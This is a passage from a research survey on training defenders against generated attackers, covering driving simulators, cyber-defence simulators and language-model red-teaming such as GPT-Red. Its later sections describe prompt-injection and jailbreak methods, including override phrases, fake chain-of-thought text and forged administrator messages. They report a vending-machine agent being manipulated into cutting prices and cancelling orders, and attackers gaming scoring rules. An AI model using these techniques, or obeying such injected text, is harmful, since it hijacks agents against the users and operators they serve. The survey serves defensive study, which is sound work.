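A realistic attack can still be useless for training if the agent can do nothing about it. For example, a driver might plausibly swerve into the car in the next lane and leave it no time to respond. If braking, steering and accelerating all end in the same crash, they all receive about the same penalty, so the policy can't learn which was better.

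Mei and colleagues argue that training on scenes with unavoidable crashes makes the policy too cautious. Nie and colleagues' results fit this. In traffic generated by SAGE, a driver trained against rule-based attackers was a third slower than one trained against SAGE, and covered 50% of its route on average, compared with 69%. A driver trained without any attackers covered 62%. But Nie and colleagues did not count how many of the rule-based crashes were unavoidable, so the caution could have another cause.

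Mei and colleagues' solution is to look for the most damaging attack among those that some driver could survive:

$$\min_{\mu} U(\pi,\mu) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\pi'} U(\pi',\mu)\ge\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the lowest score that counts as safe. The constraint uses the same maximum as the regret formula for hostile opponents, and it is just as hard to compute exactly.

### Four ways to restrict the attacker

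SAGE uses the map to restrict its attackers. It starts from a model of ordinary traffic, generates a group of paths for each scene, and sorts them into pairs of better and worse. A path that obeys the map always ranks above one that doesn't. If both obey it, the path with the better balance of danger and realism ranks higher. Training then makes the model more likely to generate the better paths. In an experiment without the map rule, the model learned to take shortcuts off the road.

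To make the hostility adjustable, Nie and colleagues train one copy of the model to favour danger and another to favour realism. They then average the two networks' weights:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{danger}}$$

A developer can move $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 without retraining. Averaging the two copies' weights works because both started from the same model and haven't moved far from it. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless network.

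*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts by choosing the moment, angle and speed at which a new vehicle hits the trained car. A model trained to predict traffic both forwards and backwards in time then generates the vehicle's path to that collision in half-second steps. The program discards implausible approaches, in which the vehicle turns too sharply or mostly stands still until the car arrives, but it doesn't check whether the car could have escaped. The method needs no recordings of real crashes, and it produced a collision with the car's recorded path in every test scene, compared with 47% for CAT. The attacking vehicles also hit bystanders in 39% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the three methods it was compared with.

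*RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses real crashes to decide which attacks are believable. It trains a network to map driving behaviour into a space where safe and unsafe behaviour lie in different areas, then refines the network with movements extracted from crash videos. To choose an attack, it generates 32 paths for the attacker, keeps the six that come closest to the trained car, and selects the one nearest to known unsafe behaviour in that space. This selection step replaces the scoring rule in an existing generator, such as CAT or the later SEAL, whose attackers can react during the episode.

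AlignADV, Mei and colleagues' method, tests whether an attack can be survived. An expert driving program, which is given every other vehicle's future position, drives through each generated scene. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85% of the route. As in SAGE, the generator then trains on pairs of better and worse paths, where the better path is the one that leaves the scene solvable. The number of unsolvable scenes in a test fell from 606 to 20. The attacks stayed about as close, with the average minimum time to collision unchanged at 0.58 seconds.

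The expert's success or failure is an imperfect test of whether a scene can be survived. The expert foresees movements that no real driver could, so some scenes it solves may be impossible for the trained car. It also responds to threats only by braking or accelerating along its planned route, so scenes that can be survived only by swerving count as unsolvable. The generator then learns to avoid scenes that could have taught the car to swerve.

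AlignADV also chooses which scenes the driver practises. A second network predicts how likely the current driver is to succeed in each scene, partly from the driver's actions in 149 standard situations, and the program more often picks scenes where the driver is likely to fail. This makes the solvability test more important, because without it the program would keep returning to impossible scenes.

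### Crash rates after training

None of the four studies reports a crash rate for the same driver before and after it met the attackers. They compare separately trained drivers, including one that practised only in ordinary recorded traffic. All four also trained a driver against CAT's attackers, which gives a common reference:

| Method | Test traffic | Trained without attackers | Trained against CAT | Trained with the new method |
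|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | SAGE's attacks | 44% | 37% | 31% |
| Adv-BMT | Ordinary | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Adv-BMT | Adv-BMT's attacks | 30% | 29% | 25% |
| RCG, added to CAT | Average of seven test sets | 39.0% | 28.5% | 28.6% |
| AlignADV | Ordinary | 18.7% | 16.0% | 11.8% |
| AlignADV | Generated attacks | 40.3% | 35.8% | 31.4% |

(The test scenes and drivers differ between studies, so the rates are comparable only within a row. The Adv-BMT rows are for attacks generated once, before training.)

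Training against generated attackers reduced crashes in almost every case, even in ordinary traffic. The drivers were still poor, and even the best crashed in about a tenth of ordinary scenes. Gigaflow's driver, which had much more practice, crashed far less often on Waymax.

RCG did not reduce crashes, but it helped drivers stay on the road. Training against CAT had reduced crashes from 39.0% to 28.5% while raising the share of episodes in which the car left the road from 24.9% to 34.7%. The driver seems to have learned to escape by swerving off. Adding RCG lowered the off-road share to 31.0% and raised the share of successful episodes from 36.8% to 40.4%. The crash recordings seem to matter. When Stoler and colleagues added RCG to SEAL, success rose from 39.8% with SEAL's original hand-made scoring to 42.8%, but without the crash recordings it was only 38.4%.

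In AlignADV, most of the benefit in ordinary traffic came from choosing which scenes to practise. Making the attacks solvable lowered the crash rate from 16.0% to 14.8%, which is within the variation between training runs. This change had little room to help, because 96% of the scenes were already solvable before Mei and colleagues changed the generator. Choosing scenes by predicted failure lowered the crash rate further, to 11.8%. The complete method needed 41% fewer training steps than CAT to get the crash rate below 16%.

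Adv-BMT's advantage over CAT shrank when both kept generating new attacks against the current driver. Drivers trained with either generator then had a 22% crash rate on Adv-BMT's attacks, lower than with a fixed set of attacks from either one. In this experiment, updating the attacks as the driver changed mattered more than which of the two generators produced them.

Most of these tests use attacks from the same generator as the training, which favours the method under study. Nie and colleagues also tested their drivers on attacks from other generators, including the one based on hand-written rules. These are the crash rates:

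| Trained against | SAGE's attacks | CAT's attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| Rule-based attackers | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| CAT | 37% | 30% | 39% |
| SAGE | 31% | 31% | 33% |

In each of the three tests, the driver that had trained against that test's attacks crashed least often. SAGE's driver was a close second in the two tests with other attacks, so its training transferred best. The driver trained against hand-written attackers crashed less often on SAGE's attacks than CAT's driver did, and far less often than the driver trained without attackers. But it covered only 50% to 57% of its route in the three tests, compared with 66% to 69% for SAGE's driver. Comparing crashes alone would therefore miss most of the difference between training against hand-written and generated attackers.

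### What the recordings leave out

Stoler and colleagues began with about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents. After they removed videos with poor images, unavoidable collisions or too little footage before the crash, 144 scenes remained. They then reconstructed the vehicles' movements with image-recognition software and labelled 385 road users by hand.

A model can easily memorise so few examples. Stoler and colleagues' network memorised the crashes when they retrained all of it, so they trained only a small addition to it. GAMMA had a similar problem. In an early test in the harder kitchen, an agent scored 104 with people when Liang and colleagues had retrained only the decoder on human games, but 34 when they had retrained the encoder as well. They later found that keeping the retrained model closer to the original largely solved the problem.

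Recordings of network intrusions are likely to be harder to get than recordings of car crashes, because intruders try to leave no trace and victims may prefer not to publish what happened. GAMMA suggests training the model on many simulated attackers, then using the few real incidents to decide which codes to draw. Its success with cooks makes this worth trying, but neither the GAMMA nor the GOAT experiments included attackers.

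The recordings also show only how an intruder responded to a particular network and defender. If a new defender blocks the third step of a recorded attack, the recording doesn't show what the intruder would have done next. The decoder will still produce an action, but only by extrapolating from other cases. As the defender improves, it will face these extrapolated actions more often.

Attacks that nobody noticed are missing from the records. Suppose that 100 intruders break into similar networks, half of them noisy and half quiet, and that the existing monitoring catches 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. The records will contain 45 noisy attacks and 5 quiet ones. A model that imitates these records perfectly will produce nine noisy opponents for every quiet one, instead of equal numbers. A defender trained against it will mostly practise on the kind of attack that the existing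 monitoring already catches.

Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, because 10,000 intrusions would give the same ratio of nine to one. A developer who knew the detection rates could compensate by sampling quiet attackers more often. But those rates depend on how many attacks went unnoticed, which no one can work out from the records. And if no one has ever detected a particular technique, there are no examples of it to sample.

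## Language models that write attackers for network defence

A model fitted to recorded intrusions can only recombine what someone detected and logged. A language model has also learned from manuals, security reports and program code, so it may propose an attack that appears in none of the developer's recordings. Letting it play the intruder and choose every action, as the specialists at the network-defence workshop tentatively suggested, would require more than a million answers from the model, because an episode of CAGE Challenge 4 lasts 500 steps and training takes thousands of episodes.

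It is much cheaper to have the model write a program once and let the program choose the actions. Such a program is a *policy written as code*, and people can read it like any other script. Training works as follows:

1. Give the language model a description of the simulator and a summary of an earlier attack.
2. Have it write an attacker program.
3. Run the program against the defender for a whole episode.
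4. Turn the record of the episode into a single number, the reward.
5. Adjust the model so that programs like the high-scoring ones become more likely, and repeat.

The model makes one choice per episode and gets one reward for it, a set-up known as a *contextual bandit*. This avoids planning over 500 steps, but the reward doesn't indicate which line of the program was responsible for it.

### How Trident builds an attacker

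Trident divides the work among three fairly small language models. A simple parser first picks out the important steps from the log of an earlier attack, such as successful break-ins, and keeps only a random sample of the failures and scans. The *summariser* (14 billion parameters) then condenses what remains. The *planner* (7 billion), the only one of the three models that learns, reads the summary and outputs a strategy in a fixed format. The *coder* (7 billion) turns the strategy into Python and gets up to three attempts to fix code that crashes.

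Trident starts from a behaviour library because its logs come from hand-written attackers. Masukawa and colleagues ran 12 of these attackers in CAGE 4 and five in CyberWheel, another network simulator, and recorded more than 13,000 episodes.

The language model writes only part of each attacker. In CAGE 4, the generated code replaces three parts of the standard finite-state attacker: its table of action probabilities, its priorities among machines, and the way it processes new observations. In CyberWheel, the code replaces only the rule for choosing the next target. The existing script still carries out each step, which prevents many errors but limits generated attackers to the actions already in the script.

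The reward for a program that runs is

$$R = \sum_{e} q_e\, n_e + \frac{r}{T}\sum_{e} n_e - \sum_{f} s_f\, m_f$$

where $n_e$ is the number of times the attacker reached milestone $e$, $m_f$ is the number of times it made mistake $f$, and $T$ is the length of the episode. In CAGE 4, gaining root access is worth 0.3, disrupting a machine 0.2, gaining user access 0.1 and a scan 0.05. A failed exploit costs 0.1 and an invalid action 0.05. A program that still crashes after the repairs gets −5. One that tries to read hidden information, such as which machines are decoys, loses 10 points per attempt.

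The middle term, with $r = 2$, is meant to reward speed, but if every episode runs for the full 500 steps, it adds 0.004 to the value of each milestone however late the milestone comes. In a test on one defender, removing the term hardly changed the average damage, though the results varied more between runs.

For each summary, the planner writes eight strategies, and training compares their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_8$ with one another:

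$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Strategies with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely.

This reward does not include the defender's score. In CAGE 4 the two were strongly negatively correlated (−0.87 to −0.94), so an attacker that collected more milestones nearly always did more harm. In CyberWheel, however, the defender earns points by luring the attacker to decoys. Without a penalty for touching decoys, Trident's attacker learned to hit them repeatedly, which raised both sides' rewards. A penalty of 0.5 per decoy stopped this.

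The coder's repairs made training more consistent. When the coder had three attempts, one defender scored between −843 and −856 in three runs. When the coder had one attempt, the same defender scored −646, −741 and −1,358, so the most damaging attacker came from the version without repairs.

### Five defenders and what 628% means

Masukawa and colleagues attacked five defenders, and trained a separate planner for each. Four play CAGE 4: a graph-based defender called KEEP, two versions of a hierarchical defender called H-MARL, and a team of agents that each learn from their own observations (MARL). The fifth is a neural network that defends a 15-machine network in CyberWheel. These are the defenders' average scores:

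| Attacker | KEEP | H-MARL 3 | H-MARL 4 | MARL | CyberWheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard script | −202 | −133 | −941 | −171 | 4,575 |
| Reinforcement learning | −311 | −272 | −315 | −262 | −66 |
| GPT-4o as planner | −351 | −192 | −845 | −324 | 1,919 |
| Same planner, untrained | −499 | −598 | −1,701 | −436 | 2,108 |
| Trident | −2,084 | −850 | −2,242 | −1,717 | 36 |

(A further baseline, the untrained planner with an instruction to reason step by step, did about as well as GPT-4o.)

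The headline result is that Trident reduced the performance of the four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628%. The calculation for each defender is

$$\text{fall} = \frac{\text{old score} - \text{new score}}{|\text{old score}|}$$

KEEP's score fell from −202 to −2,084, or by about 1,881 points, which is 930% of 202. A fall of more than 100% is possible because a perfect score in CAGE 4 is zero and losses can keep growing. An average fall of 628% means the defenders' losses grew, on average, to about 7.3 times their original size.

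This average gives a lot of weight to defenders that started out well. H-MARL 4 lost another 1,301 points, a fall of 138%, while H-MARL 3 lost only another 717, a fall of 541%. The percentage is smaller for H-MARL 4 because it was already doing badly. Adding up the four defenders' losses before comparing them gives a rise of 376%.

The 99% fall in CyberWheel can't be compared with the 628% fall in CAGE 4, because CyberWheel scores start out positive and a fall of 100% takes the defender to zero.

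A CAGE 4 score also includes penalties for things the attacker doesn't directly cause. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator deducts a point each time a defender orders a machine restored. This penalty is missing from the challenge's published reward tables, but it made up 41% of KEEP's losses against the standard attacker. A score that doubles in size therefore doesn't necessarily mean twice the damage.

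The ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker lowered defenders' scores in CAGE 4 by an average of only 36%, but this figure is also misleading because it includes H-MARL 4, against which the attacker did much less damage than the standard script. Against the other three defenders, the average fall was 71%. In CyberWheel, the attacker slightly outperformed Trident and pushed the defender's score below zero, possibly because the network is small enough to learn step by step, while Trident's code could change only the choice of target.

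Trident had the advantage in CAGE 4 despite training for only 1.2 million simulator steps against each defender, compared with 4 million for the reinforcement-learning attacker. Training the planner helped, since the untrained one averaged only 183%. The comparison with GPT-4o is less informative because that model dates from 2024 and Masukawa and colleagues had developed their prompts around the smaller model.

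### The same attack written by hand

In CAGE 4, one generated attacker prioritised machines where it already had the most access. In CyberWheel, another gave up on a target after repeated failures, which helped it avoid decoys. Masukawa and colleagues present these as behaviours that fixed scripts do not uncover.

Rice and colleagues then wrote a comparable attacker by hand, without a language model or search. They used Trident's strategy format, changed six of the eight rows in the standard attacker's probability table, and made the attacker return more often to machines it already controlled. The stronger version of H-MARL scored −843 against this attacker, compared with −850 against Trident's. The released copy of KEEP scored −1,116, about half the loss that Trident had inflicted, though Trident had attacked a retrained copy.

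Although a script can do this kind of damage, the existing scripts didn't. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against eight of the hand-written attackers that came with Trident, and it scored between −99 and −206. Only one of the eight pushed its score below the −187 it got against the standard attacker. Rice and colleagues also wrote their own attacker after Trident had shown which settings were worth changing. Trident's search seems to have been useful mainly for finding a weakness that people had overlooked. Once they knew about it, they could exploit much of it with a short table.

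### Would retraining repair the defenders?

All five defenders were frozen before Trident began, so they could not learn from its attacks. The experiment therefore shows that defenders trained on scripted attackers are brittle, but provides no evidence that training on generated attackers would make them less so.

Graph-based defenders' good results against unfamiliar scripts did not predict KEEP's weakness against Trident. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) tested graph-based defenders in CAGE Challenge 2 on attackers missing from their training, including slower variants of B-line and Meander. They concluded that the graph design helps a defender generalise to new attackers. KEEP is also graph-based, but in CAGE 4 its losses against Trident were ten times those against the standard script.

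The MAL Simulator study also went no further than a cross-test, in which defenders trained on search attackers did worse against one trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning attacker trained on 15 variants of a network and then ran on 15 others, where it averaged −301, compared with −717 for the best search attacker, which was breadth-first. Against the defenders, the reinforcement-learning attacker reached more of its targets than any other attacker. The active defenders had stopped the breadth-first attacker from reaching any of its targets.

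Unlike Trident's planners, this attacker had never trained against the defenders it faced, so the result can't be due to a flaw it had learned to exploit in one particular defender. A defender that had trained with false and missed alerts still had the best average score against it. But Nyberg and colleagues did not retrain any defender on the new attacker, so their study leaves the same question open.

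Some studies do retrain. DOAR, the double-oracle method in CyGym, retrains in every round, but Lanier and Vorobeychik did not compare it with training on a competent script. An extension of Microsoft's simulator CyberBattleSim trained attackers and defenders together. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting defenders were better at withstanding sophisticated attackers. Neither project used attackers written by a language model.

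Evidence from defending language models is mixed. *GPT-Red* reports high robustness after training against learned attackers, but *PIPETTE* (2026) found that training against a more successful attacker did not guarantee a more robust defender.

The missing experiment would train one group of defenders on scripted attackers and another on both scripted and generated attackers, then test both groups on attackers that neither had faced in training. Each group would need several training runs, because results can vary widely with the random seed. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times, changing only the seed, the defenders scored −190, −219 and −317 against the standard attacker. A 100-point lead for one retrained defender could therefore be due to the seed alone.

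### Writing both sides as code

A language model can write the defender as well. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) proposes this as a general method for two-sided games. A *foundation model* is a large model trained on broad data, here a language model that can write code. In the simplest version, each side has one program. The model receives both programs and the result of their match, rewrites one side to do better, then does the same for the other. The model's weights never change, so all improvement comes from changes to the programs.

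Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a policy in small steps and can get stuck when every small change makes the policy worse. A language model can replace the whole approach at once, for example by turning a program that drives in circles into one that plans ahead. The new program may also contain its own learning algorithm.

With only one program per side, the search can still keep producing variations on the same idea. Dharna and colleagues therefore developed a version of quality-diversity search, which works as follows:

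1. Show the language model some existing programs from both sides and ask for something different.
2. Convert the new program's text into a list of 64 numbers, and find the stored programs with the most similar lists.
3. Ask the language model whether the new program is really new compared with these.
4. If it is, store it. If not, keep whichever does better, the new program or its nearest neighbour.

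Unlike MAP-Elites, this method does not need a developer to choose the axes of a grid in advance. But it compares the programs' text instead of their results, so it may store two programs that pose the same problem to a defender.

Dharna and colleagues tested the method on a game in which one player chases another. The programs included tree search, reinforcement learning and simple rules. Both the simple and quality-diversity versions of the method beat strong human-designed strategies. In a second game, one side tried to make a language model reveal a password. The attackers got past six increasingly strong defences, and the method could then write patches for the weaknesses it had found. The method comes closer to repairing a defender than Trident does, although stopping known attacks is easier than stopping new ones.

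### When the language model chooses every action

Small language models have performed poorly as network intruders. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested 14 openly available models as attackers against H-MARL in CAGE 4, for 200 episodes each. Eight never broke into a machine beyond their starting point. The four Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more explored the network but never attempted an exploit. A model specialised in security attempted more than 21,000 attack actions but succeeded in only 6.5% of episodes.

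They then combined a language model with reinforcement learning. The language model sets a goal every 20 steps, or when an action fails, and a small trained network chooses each action. In one variant, the language model also writes notes after each episode on what went wrong and reads them before the next one.

| Attacker | Episodes with a new break-in | Attack actions per episode |
|---|---|---|
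| Reinforcement learning alone | 0% | Not reported |
| QwQ-32B alone (the best single model) | 30% | 1.3 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B alone | 6.5% | 109 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B with reinforcement learning | 94% | 12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 1% | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning | 100% | 18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning and notes | 99.5% | 2.7 |

The combination clearly works better than either part, but breaking into one machine is an easy goal. The attacker in the last row made fewer than three attack actions per episode, so it can rarely have got far beyond the first machine. Shaikh and colleagues don't report how much the defender's score fell, so we can't tell whether these attackers are more dangerous than the standard script.

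The 0% for reinforcement learning alone also does not generalize. That attacker got stuck repeating one scanning action, and its reward was designed for the combined system and not adjusted for this test. In the same simulator, Trident's reinforcement-learning attacker did better than the standard script against three of four defenders.

Language models have an advantage when a network changes in ways that don't matter to a knowledgeable attacker. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers on five versions of a simulated network that differed only in their machines' addresses, then tested them on a sixth. Attackers that had learned to rely on particular addresses did much worse. The language-model attackers, which needed no such training, succeeded most often. But they sometimes repeated themselves or got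 caught in loops of invalid actions, they needed more computation for each decision, and it was harder to tell why they acted as they did.

These failures don't rule out capable language-model intruders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran attackers based on frontier models in cyber ranges, where the targets are virtual machines with real software. Without an active defender, the attackers achieved between 41% and 100% of their objectives, depending on the range. Against language-model defenders, the attackers achieved between 0% and 55%. In one military scenario, the number of machines they took over fell from 16 to zero.

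Neither the attackers nor the defenders in these ranges were trained against the other side, so the results show the value of an active defender rather than of practising against generated attackers. Such practice would also be slow. Sessions on one of the ranges lasted an hour, and at that rate the 2,400 episodes Trident needed for each CAGE 4 planner would take 100 days if run one after another.

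## Language models trained to attack other language models

Practice goes much faster when the defender is a language model, because the attack can be a few lines of text and testing it takes one run of the defender instead of an hour on a cyber range. A *prompt injection* is text meant to make a language model obey instructions from someone with no authority to give them. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse.

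Prompt injections can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the application developer's rules, such as a rule never to reveal a PIN. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read while working for someone else. The victim is usually that person, who may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

### From stored prompts to learning attackers

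The language-model counterpart of a behaviour library is a stored set of attack prompts. Developers collect these from real incidents and from *red-teamers*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to *GPT-Red*, these sets are so small that a model quickly learns their particular patterns and remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues proposed using a language model to generate more attacks. Early systems of this kind either prompted a language model to write attacks without training it to do so, or trained it on a few narrow goals. Rainbow Teaming, a quality-diversity search for attack prompts, followed in 2024. Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that developers used it to test and improve the safety of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model.

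Attacker and defender can also learn together, as in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent. GPT-Red, which OpenAI presented in July 2026, applies self-play on a much larger scale. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computation as in the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent commercial models.

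### What the attacker may change

OpenAI built most of the practice scenarios from tasks that its models already trained on. If the task is web research, for example, the program pauses the defender when it opens a search result and lets the attacker rewrite that result. Other scenarios involve emails, calendars, code repositories and the outputs of other software. In some, the attacker must submit an image, such as an advertisement on a web page or a scanned document. Reusing training tasks saves a lot of labour, because every new task that OpenAI creates to make its models more capable can also become an attack scenario.

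The attacker may change one tool response or a few ordinary files. It can't change how the search tool works or edit files with special authority, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the content it is about to alter. It can't see the defender's weights, but it can run the defender a limited number of times. After a test run, it sometimes sees everything the defender wrote and did, and often the probability the defender assigned to each piece of text. These probabilities can show that a failed attack nearly succeeded.

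GPT-Red has an advantage over a criminal who plants text on a website, because the criminal would rarely know what the user had asked or be able to read the defender's reasoning. But the criminal could also send the user an email that makes the website look trustworthy, while GPT-Red normally has to put its whole attack in one place. A defender that resists GPT-Red has therefore passed a hard test against single-source attacks, but may never have faced an attack that combines several sources.

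### One round of self-play

Each round of training has seven steps:

1. Choose a task and one of several defenders.
2. Choose the place where the attacker may write and a goal for it, such as sending simulated private data to an outside address.
3. Let the attacker draft attacks and test them on the defender until it is satisfied or runs out of time. Keep only the attack it finally submits.
4. Check that the attack obeys the rules. If it doesn't, the attacker's reward is zero.
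5. Insert the attack and let the defender carry on from that point.
6. Check whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Adjust both models so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely.

For indirect injections, we can write the rewards in simplified form as

$$r_{\text{attacker}} = v\,s, \qquad r_{\text{defender}} = (1-s)\,c$$

where $v$ is 1 if the attack obeyed the rules, $s$ is 1 if it reached its goal, and $c$ is 1 if the defender completed the task. Each is otherwise zero. The game isn't zero-sum, because neither side earns anything if the defender resists the attack but abandons the task. Nobody could hijack a defender that refused all work, but it would never earn a reward either.

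Direct injections are easier to score than jailbreaks. A program can check whether the defender revealed the PIN or broke a formatting rule, and the game is often zero-sum. A defender's answer to a jailbreak usually can't be scored with a yes or no, so OpenAI uses a rubric that measures how close the answer came to the most harmful one possible. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it.

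### Victories that should not count

An attacker that learns from rewards will also find ways to get them without producing a useful attack. OpenAI uses programs and language models to reject attacks that break the rules, for example by being too long or using a format the real tool would never produce. If the attacker replaces an image, the new one must still contain the facts the user's task requires. This resembles the driving researchers' rule that a scene must be survivable.

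Jailbreaks need two further checks. One rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer. The other rejects prompts that don't look like a plausible conversation with a user.

Attackers are still credited with some wins they don't deserve. In one direct-injection task, the developer's instructions banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. *GPT-Red* describes such ambiguous cases as common tricks of its attackers. They are like an intruder exploiting a bug in a network simulator, and they can harm training, because a defender that loses points for answering in Chinese may learn to refuse a reasonable request.

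### Frozen, tool-using and jointly trained attackers

Unlike a simple prompted attacker, GPT-Red tests its attacks before submitting them and learns from the results. OpenAI studied testing and learning separately, in smaller experiments on direct injections.

To study testing, OpenAI used an attacker that it did not train further. One version wrote each attack independently of the others. The other wrote them one after another and saw the defender's response to each. With the same number of defender runs, the attacker that saw the responses succeeded on more tasks, and its advantage grew with the number of runs.

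OpenAI then trained defenders against three kinds of attacker. The first was a frozen language model that wrote attacks from instructions alone. The second was also frozen but could test its attacks on the defender and revise them. The third could also test and revise its attacks, and it kept learning alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the third kind improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

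But the test may have favoured self-play. OpenAI measured robustness on its direct-injection benchmarks. The main collection has five sets of attacks from OpenAI's own attackers and one from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people attack and defend passwords. Most of the five sets come from trained attackers. Those attacks would probably be more familiar to a defender that had practised against a trained attacker than to one that had met only frozen attackers.

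Training showed little sign of the cycling seen in the guard example. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and fell when the defender learned to stop it, but later attackers were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, old or new. When OpenAI trained only the attacker and left the defender fixed, the attacker did well mainly against that defender and more often settled on a single style of attack.

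### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments, self-play with one defender often led to mode collapse, even though the defender was learning too. A hypothetical example shows why more defenders can help. Suppose the attacker can either pretend to be an administrator or imitate the defender's own reasoning. Pretending to be an administrator works 90% of the time against defender 1 but 5% of the time against defender 2. Imitating the defender's reasoning works 60% of the time against both.

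| Attacker's strategy | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pretend to be an administrator | 90% | 5% | 47.5% |
| Always imitate the defender's reasoning | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Test the defender, then choose | 90% | 60% | 75% |

An attacker trained only against defender 1 gains nothing from using any method except the administrator trick. With both defenders, it gets the most reward by finding out which one it faces and choosing accordingly, so it has to keep both methods. It needs the test runs to do this. If it couldn't tell the defenders apart, it would end up using only imitation, the best single method. The defenders also have to differ, because training against ten copies of defender 1 would again reward only the administrator trick.

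OpenAI therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, including some highly robust to different kinds of attack. In one test, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen models. OpenAI then tried the attacks GPT-Red had found for each model on the other eight. They did not always work, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each model's weaknesses instead of relying on one universal attack.

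Like the payoff distance for the guard's attackers, this test compares attacks by which defenders they beat. But it did not include an attacker trained against a single defender, so it doesn't measure how much of the variety came from training against nine. OpenAI's evidence for that comes from its early experiments, for which *GPT-Red* gives no figures.

### What GPT-Red learned to do

Early in training, the attacker mostly told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later it began to write text that resembled the defender's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. A defender that mistook this text for its own reasoning would carry out the attacker's plan. Other researchers independently discovered the same kind of attack at about the same time, so it is not specific to OpenAI's simulator. In another task, GPT-Red worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly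 narrowing down the possibilities.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. The defender was GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. OpenAI's announcement reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human competitors. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it couldn't test its attacks and considerably better when it could, so much of GPT-Red's lead over people may come from testing and revising its attacks, with training adding the rest.

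Training mattered most on difficult tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same tools and ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. The two models progressed at a similar rate on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation that was close enough to the real system for the attack to transfer. It then sent the real agent a message with false details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

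These results don't show that GPT-Red is better than people at every kind of attack. *GPT-Red* cautions that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that the model misses. The competition gave both sides the same scenarios, so it didn't test the ability to invent new ones.

### What GPT-5.6 was tested on

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red, then used it to generate attacks that GPT-5.6 learned to resist as part of its wider training. GPT-5.6 was therefore not one of the defenders that GPT-Red had trained alongside. OpenAI had already been training its models on attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red for about six months, so GPT-5.6's predecessor was not a baseline without this kind of training.

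OpenAI kept some material out of training to test whether GPT-5.6 could resist attacks beyond those it practised on. It ran each attack in a collection from GPT-Red several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by success rate. It then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also held back one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands.

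In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 live in the competition scenarios and could test and revise its attacks as usual. OpenAI also replayed the attacks that people had written for the competition. For direct injections, OpenAI used live attacks by GPT-Red and stored sets of attacks from earlier attackers, one of which specialised in imitating the defender's reasoning.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Could the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
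|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, and tasks kept out of training | No | GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| GPT-Red, indirect injections | Yes | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red, direct injections | Yes | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| Stored imitations of the defender's reasoning | No | 4.1% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | No | None succeeded, after one grading correction |

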